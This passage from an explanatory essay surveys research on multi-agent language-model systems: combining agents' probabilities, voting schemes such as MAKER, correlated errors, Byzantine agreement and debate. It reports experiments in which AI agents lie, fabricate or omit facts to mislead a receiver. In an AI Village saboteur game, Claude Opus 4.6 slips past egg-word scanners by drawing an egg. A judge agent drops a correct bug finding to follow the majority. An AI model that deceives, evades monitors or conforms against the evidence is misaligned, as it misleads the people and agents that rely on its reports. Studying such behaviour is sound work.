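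Multiplying the agents' odds goes wrong in a different way if they share some evidence. Suppose that all three also see an inspection that is right 75 per cent of the time. It reads "faulty", which makes the odds 3 to 1, but every private sensor reads "sound". Each agent multiplies 3 by 3/7, gets odds of 9 to 7, and reports a 56 per cent chance of a fault. Multiplying the three reports gives about 68 per cent, because the calculation counts the single inspection three times. The correct rule for *n* agents divides the repeats out:

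O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / Oₛⁿ⁻¹

Here Oᵢ is the odds that agent *i* reports, and Oₛ is the odds from the shared evidence alone. In the example, O is (9/7)³ / 3², or about 0.24, which is a 19 per cent chance of a fault. Each agent's odds make a fault slightly more likely than not, but together the three agents hold good evidence that the machine is sound. This is a numerical example of a hidden profile, and a vote among the three would give the wrong answer.

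Chu and Shen scored the methods by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, where lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.693. With the useful inspection, the corrected rule scored 0.398. Plain multiplication, which counted the inspection three times, scored 0.638 and so lost most of the benefit of the evidence. The two Qwen models tested reported their own probabilities accurately enough for the corrected rule to recover the exact answer in all 32 combinations of readings.

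The rule requires that the private readings be independent given the machine's true state. Readings from three sensors with the same manufacturing fault would not be. If the sources differ in quality, their accuracies must also be known. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), a study of agents that investigate cyberattacks with faulty tools, notes that the best weight for an independent source of known accuracy is the logarithm of its odds of being right. With these weights, one sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs two opposing sensors that are each right 70 per cent of the time, because its odds of 9 are greater than their combined odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4.

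No rule for combining probabilities can help if the probabilities don't contain the relevant information. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the warehouse sent. Each must report a 50 per cent chance that the connectors match, whatever it has seen. If the agents exchange the connector names, they can tell whether the order is right. In a version that added capacity and temperature requirements, pooling probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave all 60 correct.

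An agent that sends facts instead of probabilities has to choose which facts to send. In another task, one agent had an error code, another had a manual of 16 or 64 entries, and messages could total only 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual had to write without knowing the code, a fixed program that sent as many entries as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the Qwen models chose the entries themselves without knowing the code, they sent fewer than would fit, and the larger model included the right entry in only 19 cases. When the other agent sent the code first, both models got all 100 right.

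The ask-first approach helps only if the agent actually asks. Gemma, a smaller model from another family, left the code out of 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, slightly fewer than the 37 it got without asking. It answered correctly whenever both the code and the entry arrived. A compact encoding could also make the question unnecessary, because it let the entire small manual fit into one message.

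In a version with 1,024 entries, the receiver was at fault. The larger Qwen model received the full encoded manual but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. Given more room to reason, it answered all 25. A memory that keeps only part of a discussion may also sit between sender and receiver. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found that group decisions followed the balance of evidence retained in the memory rather than the merit of individual facts. An agent can therefore disclose the decisive fact and still have it outnumbered by less important ones.

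### Catching a liar by comparing reports

Every agent so far has been honest, but Anthropic also tested what happens when a source lies. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Its only information came from four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts relevant to the decision, and nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

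The researchers compared the listener with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" permanently drops a scout after it contradicts two others. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and knowing who the liar was, and this order held in four scenarios.

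The second policy works by elimination. Suppose that exactly one of four scouts lies and that honest scouts make no mistakes.

1. Scouts 1 and 2 both report on the north road. Scout 1 reports free-flowing traffic and scout 2 reports a jam. One of them is lying, which clears scouts 3 and 4.
2. Scouts 2 and 3 agree about the coast road. This proves nothing, because the liar sometimes tells the truth. If the liar lies half the time, the agreement lowers the chance that scout 2 is the liar from one in two to one in three.
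3. Scouts 2 and 4 contradict each other about the valley road. Scout 4 is already in the clear, so scout 2 must be the liar.
4. The listener discards everything scout 2 has reported, including its earlier claim about the north road, and relies on the other three.

An occasional liar does less damage per decision but takes longer to catch. Suppose that at each decision the liar and one randomly chosen honest scout report on the same road. A scout that lies half the time takes five decisions on average to contradict two different scouts. One that lies a fifth of the time takes 12 or 13, by which point a run of 10 to 15 decisions is nearly over.

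The elimination rule can fail if either assumption is false. Honest scouts that misread a speed or use different names for the same road will contradict each other and may look like liars. If two liars agree on a false story, each can contradict an honest scout, and the rule will then throw out the honest one.

The method can't work if the reports don't overlap. When each scout covers its own road, no report can contradict another, and any of the four could be lying. The listener would have to take a road and see how fast the traffic moved, or get evidence elsewhere. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* surveys statistical methods that estimate each source's error rate from how often the sources agree. These methods also depend on overlap, as does rewarding agents for reports that match their peers'. A hidden profile is the extreme case because only one agent holds each decisive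 fact.

When agents' evidence partly overlaps, it may show that one of them is lying without showing which one. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) showed five agents different parts of an object's movements and asked where it ended up. Exactly two agents had seen the last move. When both witnesses were honest, the second witness and a majority of the other agents found the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs. When the researchers made one of the witnesses lie, the figure fell to 14.2 per cent.

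The three agents who had not seen the last move had one witness's word against another's, and they could answer "unknown". Yet by the last round of discussion, 70.7 per cent of their statements endorsed the liar's account, and 25.4 per cent endorsed the honest witness's. The lie also did more harm than silence would have. In runs with GPT-5.5 where the would-be liar left without giving testimony, the other four agents found the right place in 93 of 120 stories.

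### Why more suspicion fixes one failure and worsens the other

Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting overall will reduce one failure and increase the other. Scepticism about claims that nobody else confirms helps protect agents from a lying scout, but in a hidden profile the right answer depends on claims that nobody else can confirm.

Suppose the shared evidence favours Alder by three to one, and one agent reports a private fact that, if true, favours Birch by ten to one. If the receiver believes the report, the odds become ten to three in favour of Birch, a probability of 77 per cent. If it ignores the report, Birch stays at 25 per cent. The receiver should switch to Birch when it thinks the report has more than about a 48 per cent chance of being true. If it gives every lone report the same chance, it will follow both the honest specialist and the liar when that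 chance is 90 per cent, and ignore both when it is 30 per cent, so to do better it needs a separate estimate for each source.

An experiment on how models respond to users shows the dial moving. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, had simulated users challenge seven models' answers, sometimes when the model was right and sometimes when it was wrong. A good agent gives way only in the second case. The researchers borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a general readiness to respond:

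d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is how often the agent gives way when the user is right, F is how often it gives way when the user is wrong, and z converts each rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. A higher d′ means the agent is better at telling when the user is right, and a higher c means it is more reluctant to give way whether or not the user is right.

They then told some models to change an answer only if re-examination or checkable evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B gave way to wrong users from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also cut the rate at which the model accepted valid corrections from 99 to 38 per cent. On these rates, c rises by nearly 3 and d′ by about half a point, though the starting values are unreliable because they come from rates so close to 100 per cent. With GPT-6 Luna,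 the instruction reduced concessions to both right and wrong users, and d′ did not improve. A peer's message may affect a model differently from a user's, but telling an agent to be careful looks like a weak way to teach it whom to believe.

Outside observers had a similar effect in the study by Yan and colleagues. Three agents with no evidence of their own read the discussion that included the liar and then voted. They reached the liar's answer in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, and found the truth about as often (32 runs, compared with 31). Their caution led to fewer wrong answers and more uncertain ones, which is useful if a wrong decision does much more harm than a delayed one. Trust also had a drawback in the same experiment, where Grok 4.5 pooled evidence best when all the agents were honest but did worst when a liar was present.

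Agents face this trade-off when their ability to tell good reports from bad ones stays the same, but that ability can improve. Mythos 5 had the best reported results in both of Anthropic's experiments, which a change in general suspicion alone could not produce. In Basta's study, the GPT-6 models had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8, while the Ministral and DeepSeek models were below 0.9.

### Trust that depends on the source and the situation

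Anthropic argues that human trust is conditional and that institutions help keep it that way. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and liars risk their reputations. Agents usually have no reputation to lose and no memory of each other when they meet. A direct test of the argument would give the same agents both hidden profiles and lying scouts, with and without information about each source. Other experiments test parts of the argument.

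Track records help an agent decide whom to trust. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave a model five past rounds of answers from four peers. In the hardest setting, one peer was always right and three gave plausible answers containing planted errors. The model first read only the history and wrote a profile of each peer. It then saw the new question, the peers' answers and the profiles, but not the history. On 90 questions from a general knowledge and reasoning test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.8 per cent this way, compared with 84.4 per cent when it saw the peers' answers without the history.

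The researchers then swapped the roles on the final question, so that the previously reliable peer was wrong and an unreliable one was right. Gemini's accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent. A good record is evidence about the next report only if the source and the type of question stay roughly the same. A scout could also build up a record of accurate reports, then lie when an important decision depends on its report.

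An agent with a good estimate of a partner's reliability must still decide how to act on that estimate. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model chooses three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or use some other safeguard. Each scenario states the costs and probabilities, so they could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3 per cent.

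Many of the errors came from too much testing. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was to skip a test, Sonnet bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. One such test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. In 17 of the scenarios, no available test could improve the later decisions. A test is worth buying only if some possible result would change what the agent does next and that change saves more than the test costs.

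The same models missed ways to learn that required less sacrifice. In 15 scenarios, the best first move was to assign work in a way that revealed how good a partner was, even though the immediate result would be slightly worse. Sonnet chose the better immediate result in 14 of them. In a route-planning case, relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was good, while reserving routes from two advisers showed only whether at least one route had worked.

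These results give limited support to Anthropic's claim. The right amount of trust changed with the source's record in one experiment and with the costs and later uses of information in the other. But the scenarios included the probabilities, whereas an agent in a real system would have to estimate them, often from few past reports and without learning which were true.

### A saboteur hunt in the AI Village

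In a small trial without experimental controls, AI agents both suspected innocent agents and missed guilty ones. The trial took place in the AI Village, a public project in which models from several companies each have a computer, a memory and access to a group chat. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky) describes how the project's 12 agents built a role-playing game together while some of them tried to sabotage it. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur until the next day. Saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the role-playing game unnoticed. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote out anyone they suspected.

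GPT-5 was quiet on the first day because of technical problems, and the others grew wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to find the pattern "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script it had written. Every other agent went along with the accusation, and they voted GPT-5 out, although it was never a saboteur.

Before any evidence was considered, each agent had a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur on a given day. The pattern in the blank spaces should hardly have changed those odds, because someone who searches long enough can find three letters in an innocent script too. Technical trouble also explained the silence. The unanimous vote added little if the other agents were repeating DeepSeek's conclusion without checking it. This kind of conformity also affects debates between agents.

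Meanwhile, some real sabotage went undetected. The agents built scanners that searched new code for words related to eggs, and extended the word list whenever they caught someone. Claude Opus 4.6 evaded the scanners by drawing an egg shape. Sonnet 4.5 also got a reference in undetected. Both succeeded only on their second attempt. The group caught four other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had announced its plan in the group chat.

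Because of the dice rolls, some models had several chances to deceive and others had none, so the results don't support a ranking. But the scanners have the same weakness as the scouts' listener. A check for one kind of evidence, whether forbidden words or contradictions between reports, misses deception that doesn't produce it.

### When the receiver can check only some claims

The scouts' listener could compare reports but could not look anything up. In practice an agent can often check a few claims, though each check uses resources. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models this as a game between a sender and a receiver in three settings: job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. The sender knows 12 or 24 attributes of, for example, a car, and the receiver's tools can check half of them. The receiver can make only a limited number of checks,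 and each one lowers its payoff. Its payoff is higher when its picture of the car is more accurate, while the sender gains from making some attributes look better than they are.

In the study, the sender can mislead by fabricating (making a false claim that the receiver could check), exaggerating (making a false claim that the receiver cannot check), or omitting an attribute. The receiver can err by believing too much or by rejecting a true claim, which the study calls paranoia.

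In a tournament among five models, good senders tended to be poor receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the two best senders and the second-worst receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was the best receiver and the second-worst sender. GPT-4.1 mini was an exception, coming last in both roles, and with so few models the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model skilled at deception will also be good at spotting it.

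The researchers then varied how much the receiver could check, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing and claims were free, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. The receiver's understanding became less accurate, and it rejected more true claims. Unchecked lying therefore also harms honest senders, because the receiver can no longer tell them from liars.

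When the receiver could see the truth about every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating, and the receiver's beliefs were at their most accurate. But the sender responded by mentioning only favourable attributes, and checking the claims a sender makes cannot reveal the facts it leaves out.

A receiver can treat silence as a bad sign if it knows that the sender has the information and could easily provide it. Cooperating agents often don't know either of these things about each other, so they can't tell an agent that forgot to mention a fact from one that hid it. A form with a space for every attribute would make omissions visible, but its designer would have to know in advance which facts matter. In the evacuation task, the agents could work that out only by combining what they knew.

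## Voting on every step of a long task

When several agents answer the same question from the same information, a system can act on the most common answer without knowing which agent is reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of voting in a system called MAKER to settle more than a million small decisions in a row without a mistake.

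The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Language models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and failed with more. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

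### One move, several votes

MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy for choosing the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, and both go into the next agent's prompt.

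For every move, the system follows the same procedure:

1. It sends the prompt to the model several times and treats each reply as a vote.
2. It discards any reply that is too long or breaks the required format, and asks again.
3. It counts identical replies together. Both the move and the resulting position must match.
4. It accepts the first answer that leads every other answer by *k* votes.

To find the chance that a step is right, suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong votes go to a single wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and let *w* be the number of wrong votes in it. The sequence has *w* + *k* right votes, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins, and the probability is pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its reversal,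 whatever *w* is. Every winning sequence has a reversal, so these are also the odds that the vote ends on the right answer. As a probability, this is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is this number raised to the power 1,048,575. With *p* at 0.99, it depends heavily on *k*:

| Required lead, *k* | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance of finishing without an error |
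|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes an error about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Reaching a lead of four takes just over four votes per step on average, because most steps get no wrong votes.

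Meyerson and colleagues estimated several models' error rates on a random sample of moves, then projected each model's cost for a 95 per cent chance of finishing. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B had the lowest cost, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because its service was more reliable. It saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, so a lead of three votes was enough. The first vote on each move used a temperature of 0, which makes the model's output as predictable as possible, and later votes used 0.1. The system discarded replies longer than 750 tokens. With at least three votes per move, the run used more than 3.1 million valid replies, and every accepted move was correct.

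### What the puzzle makes easy

The researchers supplied the strategy, so every step was known in advance and had one right answer. Most work isn't already divided this way. In a preliminary experiment, agents also proposed ways to split up a multiplication problem and voted on the proposals. This version solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. A program can still compare answers in arithmetic, but two agents that write the same finding in different words would split their votes unless another program or model recognised that the answers were equivalent.

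The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that *p* is the same for every step. Before the full run, the researchers had the model answer 10,000 sampled moves twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. That rules out strong correlation, but at this error rate each pass would contain only about ten mistakes, too few to reveal a rare step on which the model often fails.

The full run contained such a step, move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some replies, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk, 14, for the top one. It then moved disk 13 to that peg, where the top disk was actually disk 2. These replies gave the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so they counted as two answers and split the wrong vote. The correct answer won, and its lead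 kept growing with extra samples. A program that checked the rules or recomputed the disputed step would have rejected the illegal move without a vote.

If the model had been right only 40 per cent of the time on that step, with all its wrong votes on one answer, requiring a lead of three votes would have produced the right move 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten less than 2 per cent of the time. More votes make the system more likely to choose whatever answer the model gives most often, and a single step like this can ruin a run even when the model's average accuracy is excellent.

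Discarding overlong or badly formatted replies helped with this problem. Once a reply passed about 700 tokens, its chance of being wrong rose to around one in ten, and bad formatting was often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. This happened on many more moves when a program repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them.

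### Condorcet's argument and the number of real votes

The case for voting goes back to work the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, a majority is more accurate than a single voter and approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78 per cent of the time, among seven 87 per cent and among 21 about 97 per cent. Voting reduces accuracy when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among seven is right 29 per cent of the time.

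Voters who make the same mistakes add less. A standard formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*, but correlated errors partly move together, so averaging removes less. For seven agents, it gives:

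| Correlation between errors, ρ | Effective votes from seven agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

The effective number of votes can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 at a correlation of 0.4, however many agents vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes averaged errors, not the accuracy of a majority, so seven agents worth 2.1 votes will not necessarily perform like two independent ones.

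*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Independent voters with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent under independence.

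Some of those errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of the items too. But Kohli also found an effective number of about two on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the panel was right 93 per cent of the time. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

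A panel can still be useful, because nobody can pick the best model without an answer key. The nine models averaged 67.5 per cent on the main set, so the vote gained 4.5 points over a model picked at random. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only 2.6 votes but together outperformed every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 90.5. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

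### When every voter is wrong

A vote cannot select an answer that no voter gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore measures how often all the models in a group fail on the same question. If this happens on a fraction β of questions, no vote among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of them. In one test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent.

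Correlations between pairs of models do not determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two of them err independently. All three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. Or exactly two might be wrong on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest, so the three never all fail together. The correlation between any two models is zero in both cases.

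The form of the question matters too. Chen tested models on 79 graduate-level science questions and found that when they chose from listed options, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that none of them got right. Listed options let some models guess correctly, and agents at work seldom have such a list.

MAKER polls one model repeatedly, which risks collecting votes that share the same errors. In one of Chen's tests, repeated samples from a single model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. At 0.80, seven samples are worth 1.2 independent votes. MAKER avoided this problem because its steps were so small that most errors were occasional slips, which resampling corrects. Resampling is less likely to help when a model misunderstands a question, because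 it will probably misunderstand it again.

### Shared training or hard questions?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that replacing weak voters with strong ones may make a group less varied.

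Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboard data but also estimated each question's difficulty. They tested whether models still agreed more than their abilities and that difficulty would predict. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found a similar drop across 27,842 questions, from a median agreement of 0.498 to a residual correlation of −0.018. However, a smaller group of models kept a small positive correlation on new questions.

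Independent voters can fail together if a question is hard for all of them. But these analyses measure difficulty only by how many models got the question wrong, so a misconception shared by the models also makes a question look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which made them look almost uncorrelated. The correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't yet show which explanation is right. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and on the main set this explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall, though this measure would miss questions that are easy for people but hard for every model.

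The system acting on the vote gets an equally wrong result whether the voters share a misconception or the question is hard for all of them, but the remedies differ. Adding a voter with different training may correct a shared misconception, while a question that is hard for everyone needs better evidence or a more capable model.

Even where variety lowers the correlation, it may do little for the result. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a fraction *p* of false claims, the rate at which both do is

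p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* at 20 per cent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent, while halving *p* at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2 per cent. The researchers trained classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by the same 0.10, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of classifier, it rose slightly.

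Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. For example, a tester can ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both statements, they share an error. The check will miss two models that both get the comparison backwards, because each model's answers are consistent with each other.

### Voting or talking until enough agents agree

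A group can also settle a question by discussing it until enough members accept one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents to agree. Groups of three Llama 3 agents answered questions from six datasets.

Consensus did slightly better on knowledge tests, by 2.8 per cent on average. Voting did better on reasoning tests, by 13.2 per cent on average, but the gap varied widely. With the smaller model, voting scored 54.8 per cent on murder mysteries and consensus scored 28.4, while on another reasoning test the two were level. The voting groups also talked for more rounds, 3.4 on average compared with 1.4, so the decision rule may not explain the whole difference.

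Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting keeps several lines of reasoning open, while consensus makes agents check the same statement repeatedly. Approval voting, in which an agent may support any number of answers, produced no decision in 59 per cent of cases because agreeable agents approved everything. In a separate test, accuracy fell slightly as agents conferred for more rounds before voting.

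### Agreement despite faulty members

All these voters were trying to answer correctly. Computer scientists have a stricter model, in which some members may do anything, including telling different members different things. They call such members Byzantine, after a thought experiment by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones, so a group of four can tolerate one and a group of seven can tolerate two.

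Three members are too few to tolerate one faulty member. Suppose an orchestrator tells two agents, A and B, whether to deploy a program or wait. B receives "wait", but A reports that it received "deploy". B can't tell whether the orchestrator sent conflicting orders or A is lying, because it would see the same messages in both cases.

With a third agent, C, the honest members can always agree. If the orchestrator lies, the three agents exchange the orders they received and apply the same rule to the same list. If A lies, B and C each have two correct copies of the order, one from the orchestrator and one from each other, which outnumber A's report. The bound applies when a member can misreport what it heard from another. Signed messages prevent this, so fewer members are enough if messages arrive on time.

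The protocol guarantees that honest members act on the same value, and that this is the sender's value if the sender is honest. It doesn't guarantee that the value is true. If the sales database is missing the northern region, seven honest agents can still agree on an incorrect figure of $4.2 million. The bound also assumes that at most *f* members are faulty, and a misconception shared by five of the seven agents breaks that assumption even if none of them is a traitor.

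In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, an AAAI conference paper, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to language models by weighting answers by confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1, then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group accepts the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. In one example, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, so the group accepts 6, the correct answer.

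The researchers tested groups of seven agents in which six were "Byzantine", well above the classical limit of two. When all the agents could communicate and a classifier estimated each model's confidence from its internal activity, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14 to 100 per cent on both mathematics and safety questions. When agents stated their own confidence, the final share was 90 per cent on mathematics but only 30 per cent on safety.

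These results don't overturn the bound, because the six faulty agents were just weaker models. In one version, the faulty agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the honest one ran on GPT-4o mini. Each test used ten questions chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one didn't. The experiment shows that confidence can identify the better of two models on selected questions. Under this rule, a real Byzantine agent could claim a confidence of 1.0 and outvote six honest agents that each reported 0.9. Reading confidence from internal activity makes that harder, but it requires access to every agent's model, which companies rarely give each other.

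### Different parts, different questions

Every method here needs several agents to answer the same question, which agents that divide a task usually don't do. The data agent reports revenue, the analyst explains it and the writing agent describes it, so only one agent answers each question. Similarly, the two coding agents built different features, so they had no competing versions to choose between. When agents answer the same question but hold different facts, as in the choice between Alder and Birch, a vote can go against the evidence.

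A designer could create votes by copying each role, but seven data agents would cost seven times as much as one and could all repeat the same database's error. Seven writing agents would produce seven different paragraphs, leaving no exact matches to count as votes. Voting within each role also doesn't check whether the outputs of different roles fit together, so even unanimous votes would not have caught the mismatched quarters in the sales report.

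## Seven judges who confer: what debate does to disagreement

A vote counts answers that agents reached separately. In multi-agent debate, the agents read one another's answers before the count, in the hope that good arguments will persuade those who got the question wrong. Du and others introduced the method for language models in 2023. It usually works like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
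2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons.
3. Each agent answers again, and may change its mind. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A rule, usually a majority vote, picks the group's answer.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most had adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others. The agents are peers working toward the right answer, unlike two opposed sides arguing before a judge.

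Debate also lets agents conform, which means changing an answer because other agents gave a different one, rather than because of the reasons they offered. Persuasion and conformity can produce the same final vote, so telling them apart takes controlled experiments.

### Near-unanimity after one round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) followed seven judges, each a model from a different company, through three rounds of debate. The judges had to decide whether each of 600 pieces of code written by other models was correct. Shu knew the right verdicts from running the code against a full set of tests, but the judges could not run anything. They first gave their verdicts alone. In each later round, a judge saw the six others' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, without names and in random order.

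Shu dropped a piece of code once any judge's reply contained no readable verdict. On the 291 pieces that remained to the end, the judges moved almost at once from frequent disagreement to near-unanimity:

| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Individual verdicts changed | 4–3 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | – | 10 |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 0 |

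The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent, a gain of two pieces of code. On a slightly larger set of 323 pieces, 96.3 per cent of the verdicts that changed in the first round moved to the side that most of the judge's peers had taken. (This leaves out six cases in which the peers were tied.)

Before debate, the majority was wrong about 24 of the 291 pieces, and the judges had split on 16 of those. After three rounds it was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. Shu concludes that debate erased a warning signal, since split votes had marked two thirds of the errors. But the signal was weak on these pieces even before debate. The judges had split on about 60 per cent of them, and split verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for unanimous ones. Close splits were more informative across the original 600 pieces, where the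 majority was right in 65.3 per cent of 4–3 splits and 85.5 per cent of other cases.

### What made the judges agree

To find out why the judges converged, Shu repeated the first round with different information. At the start, the judges were unanimous on 43.2 per cent of the 280 pieces that had readable verdicts in every version.

| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts | Share of full debate's increase |
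|---|---|---|
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Their peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Their peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

The judges in the first row saw nobody else's verdict, so conformity can't explain their results. They still changed about as many verdicts as the judges in a full debate, and most of the disagreement disappeared. The 96.3 per cent figure doesn't by itself show conformity either, because with only two possible verdicts, a minority judge that changes its mind always joins the majority, even if it doesn't know the majority's verdict.

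Seeing the real verdicts increased unanimity by another six percentage points, and seeing the reasons added 4.3 more (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Even that last increase may not be entirely due to persuasion, since the reasons also made the prompt longer. In one case that does look like conformity, a judge that had correctly found a bug dropped its objection, citing the majority's view rather than anything in the code.

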